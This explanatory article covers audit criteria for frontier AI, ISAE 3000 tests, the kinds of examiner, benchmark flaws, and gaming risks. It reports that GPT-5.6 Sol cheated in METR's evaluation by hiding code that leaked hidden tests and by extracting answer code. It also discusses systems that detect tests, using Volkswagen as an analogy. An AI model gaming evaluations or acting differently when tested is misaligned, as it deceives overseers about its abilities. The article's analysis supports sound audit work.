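# Public Audit Criteria for Frontier AI and the Protection of Independent Academic Safety Research

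## What are audit criteria, and who examines frontier AI models?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Such models, which power products like ChatGPT and Claude, can answer questions, write code and carry out long tasks on a computer. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Because the same model can help a nurse draft a letter or a criminal probe a hospital's network, customers, insurers and governments want to know what it can do and how well its developer guards against misuse. One way to find out is an AI audit, in which someone other than the developer examines the model or the company and judges it against stated criteria.

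AI audits have moved quickly from proposal to policy. In September 2026, executives of six technology companies signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. That same month, California's governor signed one law on standards for the organizations that would employ evaluators and another that creates a registry of them, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). What counts as an adequate AI audit is still unsettled, and a group of experts is due to advise the governor in November on whether California should set standards for it.

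### Models, evaluations, audits and research

Several laws define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead defines it as a general-purpose model that is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. A compute threshold is easier to apply, but it stays fixed as the best models improve, and a model's capabilities are a better guide to its risks than its training compute.

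An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. The evaluator gives the model questions or scenarios and analyzes its responses. Some evaluations measure capabilities, such as hacking, and others test for bad behavior, such as lying or doing things nobody asked for. The result is a finding, for example that the model solved 12 of 40 hacking tasks.

An audit goes a step further and ends in a judgment, for instance that the model meets its developer's published standard for release. The evidence for that judgment can include evaluation results as well as facts that no test of the model reveals, such as how the company protects the model from theft or who has the power to stop a release. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit strictly. It must check a developer's safety and security claims, compare its systems and practices with relevant standards, and draw on deep access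 to non-public information. They wrote that auditing of this kind did not yet exist at the end of 2025, although they counted one outside review of an Anthropic risk report among the first examples of the lowest of their four levels of assurance. Other writers use the word more broadly. For example, *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) includes exploratory evaluations and ongoing monitoring. The broader usage can mislead readers, who may assume that a model that "passed an audit" was judged against a set standard.

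Independent research differs from both because the researcher, who may work at a university, at a nonprofit or alone, chooses the question and publishes without the developer's approval. It does not have to produce a pass or fail result, and it can examine the audit criteria themselves.

### One claim, taken apart

Suppose a developer states that its model "gives no meaningful help with a cyberattack." Nobody can audit this claim as it stands, because the developer hasn't specified who is being helped, what the help is compared with, or how much help is meaningful. To reach a verdict, an auditor needs six things. The details below are invented.

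| Part of the audit | What it might be for this claim | Part of the criteria? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | People with basic computing skills break into a small company's network | Yes |
| Measure | The share of attempts that succeed with the model's help, minus the share that succeed with a web search engine alone | Yes |
| Scoring rule | An attempt succeeds only if the participant copies a protected file within eight hours | Yes |
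| Threshold | The claim stands if the difference is below 5 percentage points | Yes |
| Test items | The particular simulated networks, with their particular flaws | No |
| Evidence | Logs and results from 400 attempts | No |

Audit criteria are set before testing begins and define what counts as a pass. The test items are one of many possible samples that fit those criteria, and the evidence is what the tests produce.

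Suppose 30 of 200 attempts succeed without the model (15%) and 38 of 200 succeed with it (19%). The difference is 4 points, so the claim stands. If the scoring rule also gave credit for getting any foothold in the network, the same logs might show 60 successes without the model (30%) and 84 with it (42%). The difference would then be 12 points, and the claim would fail. The verdict is just as sensitive to how the threshold is defined. The 95% confidence interval around the original 4 points runs from about −3 to +11, treating the attempts as independent. A rule that required the whole interval to be below 5 points would reject the claim, while the rule in the table accepts it on the same results.

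Whoever writes the criteria has a lot of power over the verdict, and may not be the person who runs the tests. Stein and colleagues divide any audit into three stages: developing its methods and rules, collecting evidence, and judging the evidence. In an audit built on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks), they place the choice of metrics in the first stage and note that it requires expertise in the model, in auditing and in the danger being tested for. Running the tests is largely engineering. In the last stage, the auditor decides whether the results warrant more tests or corrective measures, and writes the report.

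Different organizations can handle different stages of an audit, or share one. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reports that in February 2025 the government institute authorized Scale AI, a data-labeling company, to assess models on its behalf, and that the two agreed to develop the criteria together.

### When are criteria good enough?

Accountants met this problem long before AI companies did, because clients hire them to vouch for much besides financial statements: greenhouse gas emissions, data security, compliance with a contract. The international standard for such work is IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. It defines criteria as "the benchmarks used to measure or evaluate the underlying subject matter." (The word "benchmark" is a trap here. In AI it usually means a set of test items.)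 Suitable criteria have five characteristics, each of which the cyberattack example can illustrate:

- Relevance: the result helps its readers make decisions. A score on multiple-choice questions about network security would do little for a hospital that wants to know whether break-ins will become easier.
- Completeness: the criteria omit no factor that could reasonably affect those decisions. The invented audit covers beginners only, which leaves out readers who worry about skilled criminals.
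- Reliability: different practitioners who apply the criteria in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results. The eight-hour limit and the protected file serve this purpose.
- Neutrality: the result is free from bias. A developer could shrink the measured difference by filling the comparison group with unusually able volunteers.
- Understandability: the readers can understand the result.

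A sixth test requires that the criteria be available to the report's intended users, so that they can understand the basis of the measurement or evaluation.

An accountant who finds the criteria unsuitable or unavailable before accepting an engagement must raise the matter with the client. If nothing changes, the accountant may accept the work as an assurance engagement only if the law requires it, and even then may not present the report as following the standard. An accountant who discovers the problem after accepting must withdraw, issue a qualified or adverse conclusion, or withhold a conclusion.

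The standard also rules out vague descriptions of expectations, so "no meaningful help" cannot serve as a criterion. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, offers a test for laws and regulations proposed as criteria. The text is too vague if two materially different presentations of the same subject could both count as properly prepared. The developer's claim fails this test because 4 points and 12 points are both honest readings of the same logs. Precision alone does not settle which criterion to use, since two clear measures of the same thing can give different answers. In ICAEW's example, one evaluator measures customer satisfaction by the complaints a firm resolved to the customer's satisfaction, while another counts repeat purchases within three months.

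Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner may presume that criteria are suitable if they are set out in law or if a recognized body of experts issued them through a transparent process, provided that they fit the users' needs and nothing suggests otherwise. This presumption does not cover criteria written for a particular engagement, and it does not appear to cover a developer's frontier AI framework, the document in which a company sets out how it assesses and limits severe risks. Brundage and colleagues list companies' stated policies as one of three things to audit against, alongside regulations and industry best practice, and describe standards for AI assessment as still nascent. Under ISAE 3000, an engagement is also more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended users chose the criteria or helped choose them.

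None of this requires criteria to be public. A practitioner can instead print them in the report, or they can stay within a closed group, such as the parties to a contract, as long as the report tells readers so. The case for publishing them depends on who the intended users are. A private document is enough when an audit serves only a developer and one corporate customer, but if policymakers, insurers and the people exposed to the risk are to rely on the audit, the criteria probably have to be public to reach them all. Detailed audit procedures are different, because ISAE 3000 warns practitioners that discussing them with the client can make an audit too predictable.

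People often conflate the complaint that audit criteria are bad with the complaint that nobody can see them. ISAE 3000's tests separate the two, which makes them a better starting point than most of what the field has, even though they were not designed for AI and the standard binds only those who claim to follow it.

### Four kinds of examiner

What an examiner can find depends first on their access to the model. With black-box access, the examiner can send inputs to the model and read its outputs, much as a customer does. White-box access also lets the examiner inspect the model's weights (the numbers set by training), its activations (the intermediate values it computes) or the details of its training. Gray-box access falls between the two. For example, the examiner might see the model's written reasoning but not its weights.

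| Examiner | Who chooses the question | Who grants access | Who pays | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Contracted assessor | Assessor and developer, by agreement | Developer | Developer or outside funders | Depends on the agreement |
| Government institute | Institute | Developer, by voluntary agreement | Taxpayers | Institute, for its own reports |
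| Independent researcher | Researcher | Nobody, for a product on public sale; developer, for anything deeper | University, grants or the researcher | Researcher |

A developer's own staff know the model best and can test it long before anyone else, but they work for a company that wants to release it. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, objected that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves" at an October 2024 workshop her organization held with Stanford, MIT and Princeton, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024). Developers usually publish their results in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model, often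 with little detail on how they reached them. Because the developer is judging itself, this work is an evaluation rather than an audit, however careful it is.

Contracted assessors are outside organizations that examine a model under an agreement with its developer. They usually work from their own offices, though Anthropic has announced a first arrangement for assessors embedded in the company. Brundage and colleagues found that the contracts tend to be confidential and custom-made, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, disclosed that OpenAI agreed to five business days of testing before releasing its Astra model, but SecureBio got four. According to the voluntary disclosure standard that SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often requires 20 business days or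 more. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment, so OpenAI's schedule partly determined what was assessed.

AI companies can also influence evaluators through money, and not only through fees. METR, a prominent evaluation nonprofit, says that it takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their products, but it has acknowledged that this and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) lists other ties, such as depending on one company for repeat contracts, owning shares in it, or hoping to work there. Its evidence that such incentives bias findings comes from financial auditing. The evidence for AI is mostly testimony. Jefferson Public Radio reports that California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan hears from evaluators that they tread carefully in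 the hope that a company will invite them back. This account is secondhand and does not measure how much anyone has held back. Some assessors publish their full reports on their own websites, but in other cases the public sees only a mention in the system card, which may not name the assessor.

Government institutes choose their own questions and are not funded by developers' fees. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements letting the US institute test new models before and after release, and that November the two institutes published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Brundage and colleagues report that the institutes' testing found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. They also report that a few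 collaborations gave the institutes more than black-box access, including access to models' written reasoning and internal documents. The institutes also compare methods through a network of nine countries and the European Union, which the UK coordinates, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

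Access depends on the developer's consent, which is a weakness. Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes for high-risk industries, mostly in the United States. They found that public bodies do more of the auditing where potential harm to outsiders is high, risks are uncertain, claims are costly to verify and the information is sensitive. They concluded that governments should take a direct part in safety-critical gray-box and white-box evaluations, which might take hundreds of employees in a jurisdiction the size of the US or the EU. Their comparison describes how existing regimes divide the work, without measuring which division is most effective.

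Independent researchers are the most free to study dangers that no developer has asked about and to publish unwelcome findings, but they usually have the least access. A university group generally works with the same black-box product as any customer, plus whatever the company has chosen to disclose. Brundage and colleagues point out that such disclosures seldom reveal the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Formal audit schemes can also overlook independent researchers. Stein and colleagues count academics and civil society among the most independent auditors, but leave them out of their main list of auditor types because the study concerns audits that regulators demand.

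The four categories describe arrangements, so an organization can move between them. If a university laboratory signs an agreement to test an unreleased model and gives the developer a say over what the laboratory may publish, it is a contracted assessor for the length of that project.

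## What can outsiders check when the criteria are public?

The case for publishing audit criteria is that readers could use them to work out what a pass means, compare developers, repeat the test, find mistakes in it, and notice when somebody moves the threshold. The evidence is stronger for some of these uses than for others. A public scoring rule is enough for some, but others also require the test items or access to the model, so publishing the criteria does little for them by itself.

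Most of the evidence comes from tests of coding and mathematics, because audits in the strict sense barely exist yet for frontier models. A coding test has a measure, a scoring rule and a set of items, though it doesn't end in a judgment about safety. OpenAI, for one, uses scores from such tests in its safety and release decisions.

### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The test tasks are coding problems that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

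GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, and METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The evaluation result depends almost entirely on how one treats the attempts in which the model cheated.

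| How METR scores a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The spread is so wide because few of the tasks are long. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the current version of METR's test suite, which at release had 228 tasks, only 31 of which took eight hours or more. If a model cheats on many of the long tasks, counting those attempts as failures lowers the estimate into the range the suite covers. Counting them as successes leaves so few failures that the estimate rises above that range. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

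"GPT-5.6 Sol has a time horizon of 11.3 hours" means very little to a reader who doesn't know the scoring rule. The rule also affects the ranking. Transformer points out that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. Under the lenient rule, which gives 270 hours, the model would look far ahead, although a fair comparison would need the other models' results under the same rule.

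The right rule depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether the model can do a week of honest engineering should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about hacking might object that a model which breaks into its own test has shown a relevant skill, and that the standard rule counts this as a lack of ability. People outside METR and OpenAI can debate this only because the rule is public, though publishing it doesn't settle the debate.

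The published details also show that the number contributed little to METR's conclusion. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged that the model did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, and it based its view of the model's abilities on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Readers can follow this reasoning because METR explained it, but they would need to see those scores to check it. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the post. METR understood this review as a check for confidential material and says the review changed no conclusions.

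Even a clear and public scoring rule may not measure what readers assume. In SWE-bench, a family of coding tests, a model tries to fix a problem in a real open-source project and passes if the project's software tests then succeed. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers of such projects judged whether they would accept the models' fixes. Their acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points lower than the automated score, on a scale where the original human-written fixes count as 100%. Anyone could have suspected a gap from reading the rule, but measuring it took an experiment, which METR could run because it had access to the rule and the tasks.

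### Comparing developers and repeating the tests

Two developers' scores on the same benchmark, under the same scoring rule, may not be comparable, because the instructions a model receives, the tools it can use and its computing budget all affect its performance. METR believes that even the wording of its tasks may have influenced how often GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. Criteria meant for comparison therefore have to specify the test conditions as well as the measure.

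Outsiders can get around the problem by running every model in the same way. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) made this possible for its benchmark, a harder successor to SWE-bench, by releasing the data and code. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, then ran the 731 public tasks on all the models it tracks with a uniform setup, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes. CAIS needed no permission from developers beyond ordinary access to the models, but it could not have produced any scores from a published scoring rule without the tasks.

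FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, shows what outsiders can check when a test's procedure is public but most of its problems are not. It is maintained by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the test conditions in unusual detail. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero. The model may use up to a million tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write), and must submit its answer once it has used 660,000. Epoch AI also publishes its prompt and code. Outsiders can therefore follow the procedure exactly, but they cannot reproduce the result because only 12 of the 338 problems are public.

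METR's time horizons fall in between. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to its analysis code and raw data, and outsiders have used them. *How to game the METR plot* found that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the best models stood in 2025, which is little evidence for a widely quoted trend. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports a separate statistical reanalysis, and a statistician who does some work with METR replied that its method for the 80% time horizon was correct and matched his own. Another contributor to the discussion noted that, for one refinement of the model, the public files hold only one data point per task, too little to learn much from.

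These reanalyses are a valuable check on METR's arithmetic and statistical assumptions, but they don't show whether a model really solved a task. An ordinary customer also couldn't repeat the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation as METR ran it, because OpenAI gave METR the model's raw written reasoning and a special "railfree" version.

### Who found the errors in the benchmarks?

Benchmarks contain many more mistakes than their users assumed. Whether this proves that everything should be public depends on who found the mistakes and what they had to see to find them.

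Epoch AI once estimated from second reviews of a random sample that about 1 in 20 FrontierMath problems had errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released on June 12, addressed errors in 147 of the original 350 problems (42%). According to the changelog, Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12.

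The owner found these errors in a problem set that it keeps almost entirely private. Public criteria would not have helped an outsider find them, because knowing that a correct answer earns one point does not reveal that the answer key is wrong. The case supports inspection by somebody with access to the items, followed by public correction. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset of it, which rival developers did not have even though people were using the benchmark to compare their models. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know who was paying, and that Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement.

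The problems in SWE-bench Verified were public. OpenAI created this 500-problem version of SWE-bench in 2024, after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 problems from the original. It abandoned the test in February 2026, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail.

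People often misread the 59.4%, which applies only to the 138 audited problems. OpenAI chose those problems because a strong model struggled with them, so flawed problems are likely to be overrepresented. The 59.4% amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. The audit did not cover the remaining 362, which may also contain flaws, including tests so lenient that a bad fix passes.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted on the forum LessWrong the next day by its own account, used Anthropic's Claude to help audit 100 randomly chosen public tasks and begged readers not to switch. It found that many of the tests barely checked the feature the model was supposed to build. In one task, the original programmers had made two opposite operators behave identically, and the tests still demanded the wrong behavior, so a model that followed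 the instructions would fail. A commenter reported auditing the whole set, finding 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable, and getting no reply after raising the issue with the benchmark's maintainers.

Others reached similar conclusions. Datacurve found that the automated graders were wrong on roughly a third of the attempts it reviewed, as VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported in May 2026. Datacurve makes a competing benchmark, so it had an interest in the result. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, dropped the test after noticing that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

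OpenAI then did its own audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew its recommendation. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents examined the flagged tasks in depth, and a researcher made the final decision, confirming 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's estimate of "about 30%" is between these two figures. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher.

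The best score on the public tasks had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score only 70%, so the leading model must have passed a good number of broken ones. Lenient tests would explain some of those passes, and so would having seen the answers in training. Either way, at least ten points of its score are weak evidence of coding skill.

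SWE-Bench Pro is the best evidence for publication, because outsiders using only public access found the problem months before the company that had endorsed the test. They needed the test items to do this, but models can memorize items that are published. OpenAI found that every frontier model it examined could reproduce some SWE-bench Verified fixes or problem details from memory, which raises the question of gaming. Auditors' estimates of the share of broken tasks ranged from 15% to 34%, partly because they had not agreed on what makes a task "broken", so audits of tests need criteria too.

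It is less clear that people find errors faster when a benchmark is public. Epoch AI announced the private FrontierMath in November 2024 and reported the large error rate about 18 months later. OpenAI released the public SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and abandoned it, also about 18 months later, although others had documented some of its flaws earlier. Both owners probably benefited from AI models good enough to check hundreds of difficult problems cheaply, and OpenAI says its own audits did.

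### Noticing when the yardstick moves

A change in how a capability is measured can have the same effect as a change in the threshold. In March 2026, METR reported in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* that fixing a mistake in its statistical model had lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. Older models' figures changed less. Suppose a company had promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above ten hours. A model measured at 12 hours before the correction could come out at 9.6 hours afterward, and the safeguards would no longer apply, even though neither the model nor the promise had changed.

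METR's correction was good, and readers could follow it because METR described both the old method and the new. They could also follow its January 2026 move to a larger suite, which raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and narrowed the uncertainty. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. METR also disclosed that it had measured how long people take on only 5 of those 31 tasks and had estimated the rest. It warned that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks the suite includes.

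Epoch AI handled its revision similarly, publishing a dated changelog and keeping the old version available for comparison. Readers need this information to tell whether a model improved or the test got easier. If a developer said only that its model "remains below our threshold," readers could not tell whether the model was safer or the developer had relaxed the limit or revised the measure.

Seeing a change to the criteria doesn't give outsiders the power to reverse it. But of the five claims for publication, the claim that it lets outsiders see changes requires the least. They need only dated versions of the criteria and a short explanation of what changed, not access to the model or the test items.

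### Published results with loose duties behind them

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated tools in hiring to get an independent bias audit and publish a summary of the results. The law sets minimum tests, and city rules specify what the audits must report. On paper, the required disclosure is far more than anyone publishes about most frontier models.

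*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the rules largely let the auditor, or some future standards body, decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. They also don't stop an audit from excluding some historical data, such as data from a particular period, as long as it discloses the choice.

Leaving a year of data out of an audit can change its result. The usual measure is the impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. Suppose a tool considers 1,000 men and 1,000 women in each of two years. It selects 30% of the men in both years, but 18% of the women in the first year and 27% in the second. Over both years the women's rate is 22.5%, and the ratio is 0.75. If the audit leaves out the first year, the ratio is 0.90. Readers will learn that a year is missing, but they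 can't calculate the 0.75 because they don't have the data.

The criteria in this example are public and the published number is accurate, yet a job applicant who relies on that number would be misled. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, collected audits done under the law and identified data reliability and the coverage of demographic groups among the areas that need attention. They work for Eticas.ai, which built software to help employers comply, so they have a commercial stake in how cities write such rules. Still, their experience fits the example, in that a law can specify the formula and leave open the choices that decide the result. For frontier AI, the equivalent would be a published threshold for dangerous capabilities with no rule on which version of the model the auditor must test.

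### Do published standards go out of date?

A published standard can also do harm if it doesn't fit the technology it covers. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that current efforts are producing inconsistent standards that quickly become outdated. In less than a year, ChatGPT moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and gained the ability to interpret and generate images, so a safety standard written for the original product would have missed much of what the later one could do. In early 2023, a program called AutoGPT combined multiple instances of a language model to carry out multistep plans, which people had assumed text-only models couldn't do. According to Manheim and colleagues, no internal audit had tested for this ability.

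Risk can change even if the model doesn't, since a model that is no use to a bioterrorist today might become useful when better biological design software appears. Manheim and colleagues also worry about numerical limits, because a company that has to stay below a maximum has a reason to go right up to it. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) went further in a preprint of the same paper, where they called creating auditing standards "actively harmful." In the published version, they apply that description to current approaches instead.

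The coding benchmarks support their point about speed. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026 and retracted the recommendation later that year. The top score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. METR enlarged its task suite in January, but in June it could not get a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol from it.

But in these cases, mostly the test items and their range of difficulty stopped being useful. A question such as "can beginners break into a small company's network more often with this model's help?" will still make sense next year, with new simulated networks and stronger models. The objection also applies to fixed criteria, and published criteria can be revised. A secret standard can go out of date just as easily, and fewer people can notice.

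Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent AI audit standards board that would revise its standards as the technology develops. They model it partly on the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which issues guidance when new accounting questions arise. The board would set broad principles, such as openness about how a company trained its model, and back them with more detailed rules that it could update. Its work would involve developers, auditors, regulators and representatives of the people whom AI systems affect. Auditors would report the failures they found even if the developer fixed them before release, so that readers know the company's own checks missed them. Auditors could leave out of their reports any safety measures that would stop working once people knew about them.

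The board that Manheim and colleagues propose is a reasonable answer to who gets to change a public standard, but there is little evidence that it would work. They argue mainly from accounting, aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals, without testing whether a board improved audits in any of these fields. They concede that a board would not by itself prevent companies from capturing the process. In one of their own examples, standards bodies have struggled to keep pace with new kinds of digital securities. A board that took a year to agree on a revision would likewise have been too slow for SWE-Bench Pro. They leave a future coalition to decide how the board would be funded and governed, and whether it should accredit auditors.

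Brundage and colleagues make two proposals that don't depend on a new institution. They want auditors to be free to define their own measures and adjust an audit's scope when new issues emerge, rather than check only what the company preselected. They also want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and the findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true. The first proposal makes publication more important, because when an audit's scope changes, readers need to know what the auditor changed and why. The second would have been useful for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR based its reassurance about the model partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and someone reading that verdict months later should be able to tell whether the trend still holds.

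## Can criteria be published without helping developers or models to game the tests?

Published criteria help outsiders check a verdict, but they also show a developer what its model has to beat. A developer that knows the threshold and the scoring rule still has to build a model that meets them, but if it also has the questions, it can train the model on the answers. Keeping the test questions secret therefore removes most of the danger. Some risk remains because some tests are recognizable as tests even when the questions are well hidden, and some scoring rules have weaknesses that a developer can exploit as soon as it reads them.

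### What is secrecy supposed to protect?

The most common worry is that developers will train to the test, but sometimes the public should want them to. If the criterion is that beginners must not break into small companies' networks more often with the model's help than without it, a developer that works hard to meet it is doing what the criterion was meant to achieve. Training to the test becomes a problem when the measure is narrower than the danger. A developer judged on multiple-choice questions about network security could train its model to refuse anything that looks like an exam, and the model would remain just as useful to someone breaking into a network. Hiding the criterion would make this harder to do on purpose, but a better measure would fix the problem.

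A developer can also inflate a score without any training, by making many attempts and reporting only the best. In their 2025 paper *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues found that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a ranking built on users' votes, before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good variants get scores that differ only by chance, the best score will be about two standard deviations above their true level. This works even if no test questions leak, but an auditor can prevent it by limiting the number of attempts and publishing all of them. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting on chemical and biological tests, worry that such practices could spread from general benchmarks to safety testing.

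Separately, test questions can leak. Models learn from vast amounts of text copied from the internet, so questions posted there tend to end up in training data, and models have already recited published answers to the coding benchmarks. Questions can also leak without being published, because the developer receives a copy of any question a tester sends to a model running on its servers.

Other details might help attackers, such as a model's correct answers about growing a pathogen or the wording that got past its filters. This is a strong reason to withhold test items, answers and known weaknesses, but a poor reason to withhold the threshold, which contains no information about biology.

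Companies also have trade secrets to protect. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe how an evaluator who sees a model's log-probabilities (its estimates of how likely each possible next word is) may be able to work out its size and architecture. An evaluator who works for several companies might also carry know-how from one to another. The researchers think safeguards used in other industries, such as nondisclosure agreements, accounts that expire and supervised rooms for reading documents, can probably contain these risks, but they did not test this. These risks come mostly from giving someone deep access to a model. Publishing a criterion such as "no more than 5 points of extra success for beginners" reveals nothing about how the company built the model.

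Brundage and colleagues want audit procedures to be transparent and reproducible wherever feasible, and criteria to be protected against gaming. To do both, an auditor would almost certainly have to decide separately whether to publish each part of its procedures and criteria.

### Public rules and secret puzzles

ARC-AGI, a family of puzzle tests run by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, is a clear example of how to divide a test. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. The scoring rule is public. The answer must match the correct grid in every cell, and the solver gets two tries.

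The foundation released the second version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025 and split its tasks into four sets.

| Set | Tasks | Who can see them | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,000 | Everyone | Learning what the puzzles are like |
| Public evaluation | 120 | Everyone | Testing one's own system |
| Semi-private evaluation | 120 | The foundation, but the tasks pass through developers' servers | Scoring commercial models |
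| Private evaluation | 120 | The foundation | Scoring competition entries, which run offline |

The semi-private set is a compromise because the foundation cannot score a commercial model without sending it the puzzles, and has to rely on the company's promise not to keep them. Competition entries run on machines without internet access, which prevents them from sending the private puzzles out. An outsider can read the rule, practice on real examples and see what kind of reasoning the test requires without learning the questions used for scoring.

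Comparing scores on public and hidden sets also gives a rough check for memorization. In December 2024, the foundation tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 model on the first ARC-AGI. In the cheaper of two settings, the model scored 82.8% on 400 public puzzles and 75.7% on 100 semi-private ones. Training on the public puzzles could explain the gap, but the hidden puzzles may also have been harder, because nobody had matched the two sets for difficulty. The gap could also be due to chance, since it is only about one and a half times its standard error. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation tried the puzzles on people first and balanced the three evaluation sets, so a gap there is easier to interpret.

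Secret test items become less useful with use because each score reveals a little about them. The 100 private puzzles of the original test were used in four competitions, and entrants had received about 10,000 scores on them, according to the foundation's technical report on the 2024 contest. If an entrant changes one line of a program and the score rises by one puzzle, the entrant has learned something about a hidden puzzle. To keep the items useful, a test owner has to limit scored attempts and write new items, which is expensive when each one takes an expert days.

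Secret items also need inspection by someone independent of the test's owner, because, as with FrontierMath, the public can't spot their mistakes.

### Volkswagen's cars recognized the laboratory

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of installing software in about 482,000 diesel cars that detected official emissions tests. Laboratories ran those tests on rollers, following a published schedule of speeds. The software detected a test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running. The car ran its pollution controls in full during a test but cut them back on the road, where it emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. McCaslin and colleagues list the case among their warnings about companies that manipulate the evidence for their own safety claims.

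Publishing the emissions limit did not help Volkswagen cheat. If nobody outside the agency had known the limit, the same software would still have turned the emissions controls on in the laboratory, and the cars would have passed. The company exploited the predictable test conditions, which correspond to the test items in an AI audit rather than the criteria.

Even so, the case shows that secret test items are a weaker defense than they seem, because they don't help much if the system can detect that it is being tested. If the EPA had drawn a new, secret schedule of speeds for each test, the car would still have been on rollers, with its wheels turning and its steering wheel motionless for minutes at a time, which doesn't happen on a real journey.

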